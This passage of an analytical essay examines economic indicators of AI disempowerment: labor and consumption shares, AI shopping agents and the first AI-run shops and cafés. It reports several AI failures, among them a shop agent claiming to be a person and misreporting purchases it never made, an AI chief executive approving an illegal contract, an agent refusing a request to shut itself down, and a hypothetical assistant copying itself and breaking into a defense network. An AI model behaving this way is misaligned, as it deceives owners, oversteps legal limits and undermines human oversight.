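The share may also omit the work of the people who build the machines. Ding (2021) explains in *Capital Flows in Global Value Chains* that standard supply-chain models treat capital as a basic input, like labor, and new machines as final products, so a payment for the use of a machine counts entirely as capital income. Suppose 20 of the chip maker's 45 cents go toward replacing worn-out equipment, and half the cost of that equipment is labor. Counting this labor would lower the network-adjusted share from 65% to 55%. If the tracker follows the standard treatment,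 even a chip with a share of 100% could come from a factory people built by hand. One would also have to check that the industries building the factory and its machines had shares near 100%.

Most of these errors make production look less dependent on people than it is, so a low share is more trustworthy than a high one, apart from the delay and the problem with Nvidia. If workers still receive a large part of what a supply chain earns, firms probably still need them, and a strike could do damage. That would be true even in a warehouse where an AI manager gave all the orders, although the workers would have no say in what the company did.

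A high share would not show whom the supply chain serves, either. A production web that sold nothing to people would score 100%, but so would a fully automated chain of farms, mills and bakeries that sold all its bread to people, who could put it out of business by no longer buying its bread. The indicator traces each dollar back to the capital and labor that produced a good, whereas detecting a production web would require tracing goods forward to see how many reach households.

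Finally, the share is no better than the labor share at showing who controls the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, expect a large rise in the capital share to increase inequality greatly unless something redistributes the gains. But the payments between companies would look the same whether or not the owners of an automated supply chain could still stop it with one command.

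## Household spending and the part directed by AI agents

Household consumption divided by GDP, both taken from national accounts, is the usual rough measure of how much of an economy's output people buy. Kulveit and colleagues put this share at around 70% in the United States and describe it as fairly stable, which they take as a sign that what people want drives most demand. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, the share would fall.

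Wages and consumption can diverge for a long time, however. The official American labor share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, but the consumption share has not. Households also spend dividends, pensions, government benefits and borrowed money.

The 70% figure also measures household choice only loosely. It includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves and medical care that insurers and government programs pay for. A yacht can add as much to it as the yearly groceries of several hundred families, so the share could stay at 70% while most people's influence as customers shrank.

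### Low shares without AI

An investment boom lowers the consumption share of GDP even if households buy as much as before. Suppose GDP is 100, made up of 70 in household consumption, 18 in investment and 17 in government purchases, minus a trade deficit of 5. Firms then spend another 20 on data centers. If everything in them is made domestically, GDP rises to 120 and the household share falls from 70% to 58%. If firms import half of the equipment, GDP rises only to 110 and the share falls to 64%. The same boom therefore lowers the share by 12 points or by 6, depending on how much of the equipment is imported.

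Firms that invest to serve customers should eventually sell those customers more, so an investment boom that never led to higher consumption would be more worrying than a short one. But even a very long boom of this kind can have causes other than AI, as it has in China. Chinese households consume only about 40% of GDP because they save a large part of their income and receive a fairly small part of national income. Their purchases direct less of production than household purchases do in the United States, but officials, company managers and savers brought this about long before generative AI. If the warning threshold were household consumption below 50% of GDP, China would have met it for more than twenty years.

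The household share might also miss part of what it is meant to detect. If automated companies traded mainly with one another, as in the "production web" story, many of their purchases would be intermediate inputs, which GDP leaves out. Only the machines and buildings they add would count as investment and lower the household share.

### What necessities cost

The consumption share says nothing about whether people can afford food and housing. For absolute disempowerment, a more direct measure is:

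Burden = cost of a fixed basket of necessities / household income

Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects on households to be uneven. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, while entertainment and anything else produced mostly by thinking stayed cheap. An ordinary price index would average these prices together. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends half on necessities and half on digital services. The price of necessities then doubles, and that of digital services falls by 90%. The old basket now costs 100 + 5 = 105, so measured inflation is only 5%, even though necessities alone now take the household's entire income.

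The formula should use the income of a household in the middle or near the bottom of the income distribution, because a few very rich owners can raise the average while everyone else falls behind.

Droughts, wars and housing shortages also raise the burden, so it needs to be compared with total output and household consumption. In a drought, food is expensive because there is less of it. If AI systems were outbidding people for electricity, total generation would grow while households paid more and used less. Ordinary productivity growth would not usually produce that combination. A poor country that exports its grain to richer foreigners would show a similar pattern, though people would still be eating the grain.

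A low burden is much less informative, because people could have one without having any influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in their worst-case scenario to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed but have no influence over the farm.

### Four degrees of delegation

Household spending could also stay at 70% of GDP while AI agents took over the choices behind it. Spending is agent-directed when an AI agent, rather than a person, chooses what to buy or from whom. People delegate these choices to varying degrees. An AI system may only suggest products, leaving the person to pick one and pay. It may choose the product and seller and fill the cart for the person to approve. A person may instead set a goal and a budget, such as running shoes for under $60, and let the agent buy without asking again. With the most delegation, the agent also decides what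 the household needs, for example by noticing that the dish soap is running low and reordering it.

The percentage depends enormously on where the count starts. This invented household spends $1,000 online in a month:

| How the household bought | Amount | Share of spending, counting this row and those below it |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $500 | 100% |
| AI suggested, a person chose and paid | $300 | 50% |
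| AI filled the cart, a person approved | $120 | 20% |
| AI bought within a budget for a stated goal | $60 | 8% |
| AI decided what the household needed | $20 | 2% |

Agent-directed spending is 8% if approving a cart counts as choosing, and 20% if people approve whatever they see.

Shops and payment companies mostly cannot observe who chose a purchase, though they can try to detect whether a person or an agent operated the checkout. If someone spends a week choosing a laptop and then has an agent pay for it, the sale looks like agent shopping. A customer who buys whatever a chatbot recommends looks like any other shopper as long as they type in the card number themselves. Counts of orders placed by agents can therefore overstate or understate how many purchases agents chose.

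### Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026

The long weekend of November 27 to 30, 2026 was the first large test of shopping agents, and it produced figures for several degrees of AI involvement. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, while agents placed about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. These figures are compatible because the first counts people, including any shopper who asked a chatbot a single question, while the second counts completed orders.

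The fraud-prevention company Forter distinguishes three measures that holiday reports tend to mix up. In its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), AI-referred traffic is shoppers who click through from an AI assistant, AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part, and agentic orders are those the agent itself placed.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents and other software to retailers, uses a broad measure of AI's part in spending. PaymentsJournal's *Agentic AI Turned a Corner on Black Friday* reports Salesforce's estimate that AI assistants or agents played a part in $14.2 billion, or 18%, of the $79 billion in online sales worldwide on Black Friday 2025. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* uses the word "agent" broadly, since the agents it describes also update delivery addresses and start returns for customers.

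Companies that handle the orders themselves report far lower numbers. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects several. CoinDesk reported that Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found agents had bought something at 55% of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample but had made well under 1% of the purchases. The payments company Adyen attributed less than 0.5% of the transactions it processed over the weekend to agents. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture's marketing and commerce business, said agents made fewer than 1% of American purchases.

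FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that purchases through AI agents on Stripe reached an annual rate of just over $1 billion over the Black Friday–Cyber Monday weekend, or about $2.7 million a day. Stripe processes payments for online businesses, which took in about $10 billion a day through it over the same weekend in 2025, according to FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion*. Agents therefore account for roughly 0.03% of the money, or somewhat less if Stripe's total has grown since.

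This fits the count of one order in 6,150 surprisingly well. On Forter's network, the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. If agents placed 0.016% of orders and their orders averaged 2.2 times the usual size, they accounted for about 0.036% of spending. The figures come from different sets of shops, so some of the agreement may be luck.

| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
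|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who used AI to choose | More than half (2026) | Trade press |
| Online sales to which AI or agents contributed | 18% (2025) | Seller of retail software and AI agents |
| Purchases that agents made | Well under 1% (2026) | Seller of fraud prevention |
| Transactions that agents made | Under 0.5% (2026) | Payment processor |
| Money that agents spent | About 0.03% (estimate) | Payment processors' totals |
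| Orders that agents placed | 0.016% (2026) | Trade press |

Nearly all of these companies would benefit if shops prepared for many more AI customers. On its page, Forter advises stores not to block agents along with other bots, and Accenture helps companies reorganize for new technology. Their incentive to publish high figures makes the low ones more believable, but it is also a reason to be more careful with forecasts. Oteh expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027, which would take a tenfold rise in a year from just under 1%, or a more than 600-fold rise from 0.016%.

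### Growth from almost nothing

Forter reported a 197-fold rise in agent orders over the 2025 peak season, which makes a 600-fold rise seem less implausible. Total spending on its network grew by 19%. If the number of orders grew at the same pace, agents' share of orders rose about 166-fold. That would take them from one order in a million to one in 6,000, roughly the share in the other count. Even after this growth, agents' share was too small to affect what shops sell.

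Other companies report very different growth rates because they start from different points. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, reports that agent sales at Shopify, which provides software for online stores, have risen 3.3-fold since Black Friday 2025, and adds that nobody has put a dollar figure on them. Agent purchases on Stripe reached 115 times their September 1 level. If that multiple and the annual rate of $1 billion describe the same peak, agents spent only about $24,000 across all of Stripe on September 1. On Forter's network, agent orders at the end of November were 16 times their level in the first week of September.

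Much of the recent growth came from people trying a new product. Forter first detected Muse, Meta's shopping agent, in the week of September 21, and by late November Muse placed 53% of all agent orders on Forter's network. Without Muse, the 197-fold rise would have been closer to 90-fold, unless its users had turned to another agent. Part of the growth in Stripe's data also came from new users. The value of agent purchases on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the Friday before, because there were 49% more users, each made about 15% more purchases, and the average purchase was about 14% larger. Over the whole weekend, 41% of users were buying through an agent for the first time, and some may not do it again.

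Detecting agents' purchases is a harder problem. An agent can pay through a protocol, using a checkout built for software, or fill in forms on the shop's ordinary pages as a person would. The share of agent orders on Forter's network that went through ordinary pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% in the week of Black Friday. Forter counts any agent it fails to recognize on those pages as a person, so agents' measured share could stop rising simply because they had become better at using websites.

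Most agent activity also happens before payment. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, found that 83% of agent activity over the 2025 weekend was on product and search pages, while payment and checkout attempts made up a little over 2%. If people lose influence as buyers, they might well lose it on those pages, where an agent decides which five of 500 products a person sees.

### Whether agents buy what people want

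People lose no influence by spending through an AI agent if it buys what they would have wanted. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes how Visa tested this in the autumn of 2026. The company told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips, 330 in all. Only 57% of the trips led to a purchase that met the shopper's needs or to a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not ask about them, for example whether the television had to work with video games.

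Fifteen trips are too few to rank the agents, because one that succeeds 57% of the time in the long run could easily have succeeded on anywhere from 5 to 12 of them. The average across agents is more reliable, and it is poor. Visa's agents mostly failed because they misunderstood the shopper, but an agent that understood its user perfectly and favored certain sellers would be a greater threat to the user's influence. It would also be harder to notice, because the purchases would look reasonable.

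A researcher can check for this by giving an agent the same request many times and shuffling the products on the page. If eight products suit the buyer equally well, an agent that ignores position will choose the top one about 12.5% of the time. If it chose the top one 40% of the time, sellers could influence it by paying for placement. To test the effect of wording, the researcher can rewrite a product's description, keep the product and price the same, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

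*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives reasons to expect such effects. It lists susceptibility to manipulation among the known flaws of AI agents and adds that agents trained to imitate human decisions may pick up human biases. Human shoppers are also swayed by eye-level placement and attractive packaging, so a biased agent could still serve its user better than the user would have done alone. A fair assessment therefore compares the agent's purchases with those the same person would make without it.

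A bias in one popular agent would matter more than one person's tendency to be swayed by packaging, because it would push many purchases in the same direction. Muse, Grok and OpenAI's two agents placed 92% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November. Meta, which runs Muse, earns most of its money from advertising. This is a good reason to test whether Muse favors advertisers, though it isn't evidence that it does.

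Assistants owned by retailers have a more obvious conflict of interest. According to Wahba, customers who used Walmart's assistant Sparky spent 35% more per order than the average customer, and the consultancy Kearney credited Amazon's assistant with $12 billion in additional sales in a year. PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) reports that people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend $2,044 over the holidays, 46% more than the average shopper.

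These comparisons cannot show whether AI persuades people to spend more or whether people who already plan to buy more are more likely to use an assistant. A shop could test this by offering its assistant to a random half of its visitors. It would need to compare returns and regrets as well as sales, since higher spending could mean that customers had found more of what they wanted.

Agents could also serve some people better than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If rich households had the best agents, everyone else could lose influence in the market even if every agent was loyal to its user. The total share of spending directed by agents would not show this loss.

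### What trading algorithms changed

Investors delegated trading to machines long before shoppers delegated purchases. Algorithms have executed most orders in some financial markets for well over a decade. Some carry out an investor's instructions, for instance by splitting a pension fund's large purchase into thousands of small ones. Others belong to high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell for their own profit in fractions of a second.

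Investors kept most of their influence as trading was automated. A pension fund that places every order through software still decides what to hold, collects the dividends, votes its shares and can sell them. Using the machine share of orders as an indicator of disempowerment would therefore have overstated how much influence investors lost.

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, investors lost the ability to step in while prices were moving. Tomašev and colleagues treat the crash as a warning about markets in which AI agents trade with each other. US regulators traced its start to an algorithm that a fund company was using to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. People had chosen the goal but set no limit on price or time, and the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute.

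High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and began trading them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic five-second pause halted the fall in the futures market, and exchanges later canceled the trades at the most extreme prices. The investors' goal, the missing limit and the exchanges' ability to cancel trades explain far more about this episode than the share of orders that machines placed.

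Shopping agents are slower than trading algorithms but may be harder to supervise. The traders' algorithms were much simpler than current AI, and an investor can judge a purchase of shares largely by its price. A family that lets an agent plan its holiday cares about noise, distance to the beach and many other things it never wrote down. Tomašev and colleagues also think agents might come to bargain with one another too fast for people to follow, much as high-frequency traders do.

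### Agents that pay other agents

The 27,000 contracts also show why a count of payments between agents would be hard to interpret. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same room for their users, where one gives way and the other compensates it. Suppose the room costs $300, and the winning agent pays its rival $20 and a third agent $2 for information about prices. The payments add up to $322, but the economy has produced only a $300 stay and $2 worth of information. The $20 has moved from one household to another. If the rival then uses it to pay another agent to give way on a different booking, the count rises again, though nothing more has been produced.

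A rapid rise in such payments could therefore mean that agents were efficiently settling small conflicts between their users, or that they were doing business with one another for purposes no user had chosen. Telling these apart would require records that link each payment to a request from a person or company.

Purchases by firms need the same treatment. Most are intermediate inputs, so they do not appear in the household share. For decades, software has reordered factory parts whenever stocks fell below a level set by a manager. Counting those orders as agent-directed would produce a large share that reflects nothing new. AI makes a difference when it chooses the supplier or decides what the factory should make, which is part of the wider question of who runs the firm.

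### What to record with each purchase

Two households might each let agents direct 10% of their spending. In one, the agent reorders coffee and paper towels for up to $40 a month, and the shop takes returns. In the other, the agent decides the family needs a holiday and books flights that nobody can cancel. Distinguishing these cases would require records of who set the goal, how much the agent could spend and whether the buyer could reverse the choice.

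Spending limits may be the easiest of these indicators to collect. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that connects to the major card networks and lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets. The companies could publish how high those limits are and how often customers raise them. Households that kept raising their limits after checking the results would probably be satisfied. The same growth in agent spending would be more worrying if people stopped setting limits at all.

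The goal is harder to record because people express it in conversation, often vaguely. Most seem to want to keep setting it themselves. In Accenture's survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, which Lichtenberg cites, 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. A useful record could be as crude as whether the person asked for a particular product, a type of product, or nothing.

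How easily a buyer can reverse an agent's purchase depends heavily on what the agent bought. Before Black Friday, flights, travel and lodging made up more than 40% of the money agents spent through Stripe, according to FinWave Japan, and such bookings are often expensive to cancel. On Forter's network, the average travel order was $509, and 4% of all agent orders were for more than $1,000. Return rates alone would be misleading, because a low rate could mean that buyers were happy or that they had no way to get their money back.

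People might also want to go back to shopping for themselves. Ami Badani, the marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, predicts that by 2030 brands will probably have more AI agents than people visiting their websites, if they still have websites. A researcher could check every year whether a person without an agent can still buy the same basket of goods, at what price and in how much time. Shopping without an agent should take somewhat longer, since people use agents to save time. But if the goods cost much more without one, or if shops no longer sold them directly to people, households would have lost a choice they have today.

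## Firms and business decisions run by AI

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how safely AI can run businesses, signed the lease and employs the staff. No AI legally owns the shop, although its website calls it the city's first "AI-owned" boutique and describes Luna as the owner.

Counts of AI-run firms can be similarly confusing, because "AI-run" could mean that a company has no employees, that AI carries out its daily operations, or that AI sets its strategy. A freelance translator has no employees but makes every decision. Luna orders a shop's stock and sets its prices, but it hired two people to work there. AI could also handle all of an airline's bookings while human executives decide where to fly. For tracking human influence, the most useful definition is a business whose main operating decisions are made by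 AI, whoever owns it. Official statistics do not count such firms, and headcount is a poor substitute.

### Companies without employees

The US Census Bureau counted about 15.4 million businesses without paid employees in 1997 and almost 30 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. They outnumber businesses with employees by more than four to one. Most are self-employed people, such as hairdressers, drivers and consultants. In the United Kingdom, about three quarters of private businesses have no employees.

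The American total grew by about 2.7% a year over that period, and generative AI contributed nothing to that growth. If 100,000 companies run entirely by AI appeared next year, they would add only about 0.3% to the total, too little to distinguish from ordinary growth. The statistic would also exclude every AI-run firm that employs people, including Andon Market if it were a separate employer.

Revenue per employee can be high for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2023, ExxonMobil took in about $5.5 million per employee and Walmart about $300,000, mainly because selling oil takes fewer people than running supermarkets. A company can also raise the figure by outsourcing jobs. If a firm with 100 employees and $50 million in revenue transfers 80 of the jobs to a contractor, its revenue per employee rises from $500,000 to $2.5 million, although the same people may be doing the same work.

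Subtracting what the firm pays its suppliers helps only partly. Output per employee then still triples, from $200,000 to $600,000, because all of the firm's profit is divided by the 20 employees who remain. And if an analyst could correct for outsourcing completely, the result would be a measure of productivity. It would rise with ordinary productivity growth, so it couldn't show whether people are losing influence.

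### From a vending machine to a café

The best-documented trials of AI managers began in 2025, when Anthropic's *Project Vend* had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop from a small fridge in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions called it the owner. The AI lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Andon Labs, which built and stocked the machines used in the trials, had similar results elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention.

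The second phase went much better. According to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with losses had largely disappeared by December, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Newer models helped, and so did some simple changes. The AI could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer.

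Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, but it was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Cash, which shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both used the same underlying model.

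People still controlled the money. The shopkeeper had no way to pay, so a person had to approve each purchase. (In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents needed no human approval to trade goods on behalf of the company's staff.) People also intervened when the AI agents were about to sign a contract for future onion deliveries, which a 1958 law forbids, and when the shopkeeper offered someone a security job below California's minimum wage. After a dubious vote, the shopkeeper announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reinstate Cash.

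Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people could not run the vending machine much better than AI could. Andon Labs had already moved on to harder businesses.

| Trial | What AI controlled | Results | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office vending machines, 2025 | Products, prices, choice of suppliers | Losses at first, few loss-making weeks by December | Approved purchases, stocked shelves, stopped illegal deals |
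| San Francisco shop, from April 2026 | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours, hiring | $40,000 of the $100,000 budget gone by September | Served in the shop, formally employed the staff, reviewed a dismissal |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Hiring, permits, suppliers, orders | More than $16,000 of the $21,000 budget gone within a month; still unprofitable in November | Prepared and served the food and drink |

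Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the AI agent Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive. Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card and told it to open a store and make a profit. The founders chose the city, the premises and the goal, and Luna chose the kind of shop. Early revenue was only about $2,000. In *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, a trade blog's account of the opening, co-founder Backlund says Luna can do each task individually but may lack something more strategic.

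By September, Luna's revenue was far below the cost of the AI, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At the pace of the first five months, the remaining $60,000 would run out around the spring of 2027, two years before the lease ends. Spending may slow now that Luna has paid for the opening, but the shop would also need customers to stay open that long.

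The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It bought too much bread on some days, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to sell sandwiches. Andon Labs says these mistakes happen because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once and so loses its record of old orders.

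The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Cheaper AI will not bring in customers, but the AI's cost may not remain a problem, since the price of AI of a given quality has been falling by about 94% a year.

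Andon Labs keeps its shop and café open to learn from them, though most owners would close businesses with these results. The number of AI-run firms therefore currently reflects people's interest in experiments more than how well AI competes. In September, the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the software behind its businesses, which lets anyone hand a company to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarizes the company's reasons. Andon Labs expects its shop and café to become profitable as models improve, but acknowledges that large numbers of unattended AI businesses could cause more accidents. If Pion proves popular, the number of AI-run firms could jump before many of them make any money.

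### Human directors and companies for AI

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human. British companies need at least one human director. Owners don't have to be human, since one company can own another, and a foundation has no owner. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares in Bosch, the German engineering company. People still run the foundation, so the lack of a human shareholder is weak evidence of AI control.

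A company with a human board can still give software control over its decisions. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment fund in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. The law did not allow software to be a director, so VITAL was officially an observer. But the human members agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it, which gave the software nearly a veto.

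Other kinds of company may offer a way around the rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that a person could create a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to an algorithm's decisions, and then leave. Many American states would normally dissolve a company with no members after a few months, and it is unsettled whether an operating agreement could prevent this. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful to criminals.

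Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue for nearly the opposite in *How to Count AIs*. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The owners would give its AI manager a secure digital certificate, and only actions taken with that certificate would legally bind the A-corp. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI systems, much as a company lets a junior employee spend up to a certain amount.

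One purpose is to let people find the humans behind an AI that causes harm. The other is to influence the AI directly. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing only Walmart would be absurd, because the company often could not have known about the rampage or prevented it, while the employee could have. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp that had to pay damages would have less of both. Its managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. Companies whose AI managers ignored such incentives would eventually run out of money.

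Luna's and Mona's records suggest that this mechanism would work poorly with current AI, which does not reliably conserve money even when instructed to make a profit. A more capable manager might respond better. But the more reliably an AI system protected its company's resources to serve its own goals, the more it would matter whether the owners shared those goals. Although the A-corp would make the owners easy to find, it would not help them control the AI.

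A firm run by AI would leave most economic indicators unchanged, because its profits would still be capital income for human owners. A law that let AI own itself would be a much larger change. The European Parliament discussed a status of "electronic persons" in 2017, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves.

### How many AIs run a company

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to count the AI systems running businesses. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's AI and send out cheap open-source agents. These agents break into a defense contractor's network, and some no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives.

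One could count a single AI here, because everything served one request. One could also count each model once, or count 18 copies of the assistant and add all the others. Arbel and colleagues would look for groups with stable, shared goals, since the law could usefully punish or reward those groups. They hope A-corps would sort AI systems into such groups, because a manager would not want to share its company's assets with an AI that had different goals.

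Counting A-corps would be easier than counting AI systems, but one AI system could control many companies. People already set up chains of subsidiaries to hide who is responsible, and AI agents might do the same. A rise from 1,000 A-corps to 10,000 could mean that AI had taken over 9,000 more businesses or that the same businesses had split into more companies.

Counting firms by underlying model would show how many are exposed to the same flaws, which a count of companies cannot. If one model ran 10,000 firms, a single flaw could cause all of them to make the same mistake, as happened on a tiny scale when Seymour Cash approved the shopkeeper's onion contract. But this would measure how much businesses depend on one model, which could be a lot even if people remained in charge.

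### What counts as a major decision

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes. This would reflect human influence more closely than a count of AI-run firms, but both "major" and "primarily" need definitions.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions in a year. AI makes 990 of them, all stock orders, with an average value of $1,000. Executives make the other ten, which concern factories and acquisitions and average $2 million. AI's share is 99% by number and less than 5% by value. If only decisions above $1 million count as major, AI makes none of the major decisions.

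A spending threshold would miss some important choices. Luna's prices affect the whole shop but involve no spending. An AI manager could also make a company dependent on one supplier through hundreds of small orders, none of which looked important. It might be better to call a decision major if it would be expensive to reverse. However, someone would have to estimate that cost, and in an AI-run firm the AI might well be the one to do it.

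Luna's first dismissal of a worker shows why "primarily" is hard to apply. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The headline attributes the firing to the AI, although people prompted the recommendation and made the final decision.

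AI's reported share of decisions also depends on who fills in the form, and at Luna's small shop it could be close to 100% or close to zero. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes pricing decisions, consignment deals and a new book club as the AI's own work. Petersson describes his businesses as having no human decision-makers, but SFGate's reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna has repeatedly asked him to remove a loose coaster that is really an electrical cover in the floor. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended.

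Surveys of executives are little help in measuring AI's role in business decisions. In 2025, SAP, a software company that sells AI to businesses, published a survey of 300 senior executives at large American companies. 44% said they would let AI's advice override a decision they had already planned, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. An executive who changes a plan after good advice has still made the decision, and neither figure shows how many decisions AI made.

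Shareholder voting is a better case because each vote is recorded. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using proxy advisers, the outside firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings. Instead, an in-house AI system would analyze data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommend to portfolio managers how to vote in the United States. If the managers followed 98% of its recommendations, one could argue that AI made nearly all of the decisions or that it made none. The managers might have followed the proxy advisers just as often. Under both arrangements, someone other than the savers whose money JPMorgan invests chooses how to vote.

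Comparing the votes with the recommendations would still not show whether the managers had thought about the recommendations. Only a separate audit of human approval would show that. Without one, the fraction of decisions that AI makes is a poor way to tell whether competition has forced firms to give up close oversight or owners are just pleased with the results, since it would rise in both cases.

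### The comparison with hired managers

Owners have let other people run their businesses for centuries. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that shareholders in large American companies had become so scattered that managers were in control. Shareholders today can't follow most of what their companies do, and few of them try. They judge managers by results, paying them more when results are good and sometimes replacing them when results are bad. On this view, owners could oversee an AI manager in the same way they oversee any hired manager.

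An AI manager might be easier to control than a human one. Its owner can replace it with a newer model overnight without paying severance, and its messages leave a record. In every trial so far, people have been able to overrule the AI when they wanted to.

A refusal by an agent called Vendo is only weak evidence of an exception, because the request it refused did not come from its owner, Andon Labs. Before a conference in June, Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at Fortune test Vendo. Lichtenberg reports that one of them asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human, and it refused. A manager should not resign whenever a customer asks, and Vendo was also right to reject a forged letter from another journalist. The refusal would have shown that the owner had lost control only if Andon Labs had made the request.

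The comparison with hired managers becomes weaker as human managers disappear. When Luna was slow to dismiss the worker, Petersson could judge its performance because he knew that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. In a business that no person had run for 20 years, there might be nobody who knew what a human boss would do. Owners could compare one AI-run company with another, but they would learn little if both used the same model and had the same weaknesses.

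To replace an AI manager, owners also need an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people and firms expect AI to take over a skill, people have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it. Dissatisfied owners might then find no people able to do the job. They could switch to a different AI, but it might have the same flaws. According to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the startup believes that safety from having humans in the loop is "a mirage" and therefore works on automated controls. If that is right, owners will increasingly rely on AI to check whether AI is doing a good job.

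To hide a fraud from shareholders, a human manager also usually needs the cooperation, or at least the silence, of accountants and other staff, any of whom might report it. An AI manager whose subordinates were copies of itself would not face the same risk.

The view that AI managers resemble hired ones seems right for now, mainly because the businesses are small and their owners understand them. It would be less convincing for a large company that had let its human managers go. Petersson thinks AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years and a healthcare business in about five. His predictions deserve some skepticism, since his own shop and café have yet to make a profit. He also advises companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business to see how close it is to replacing them. After a handover, owners could pay a few people to decide the same questions independently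 of the AI, which would preserve some of the skills they might need later.

Economists have long studied whether companies are more likely to replace a chief executive after bad results. The same measure, applied to AI managers, might distinguish owners who are satisfied with them from owners who can't easily replace them. If owners replace 20% of their AI managers after a bad year and 5% after a good one, they are evidently judging results and acting on them. If the rate is 5% in both cases, owners might have lost the ability to respond, or switching might have become so expensive that they put up with poor performance. The overall replacement rate would be much less informative, because owners who are happy with their managers also tend to keep them.

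The measure would have to exclude routine upgrades, such as Anthropic's two changes to the shopkeeper's model in 2025, because these could continue in a company whose owners had no say in them. The profit figures would also have to come from somebody other than the manager. When Vendo received too many requests at once, it recorded purchases it had not made. Owners of companies with human managers hire outside auditors for the same reason.

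## Who owns the capital

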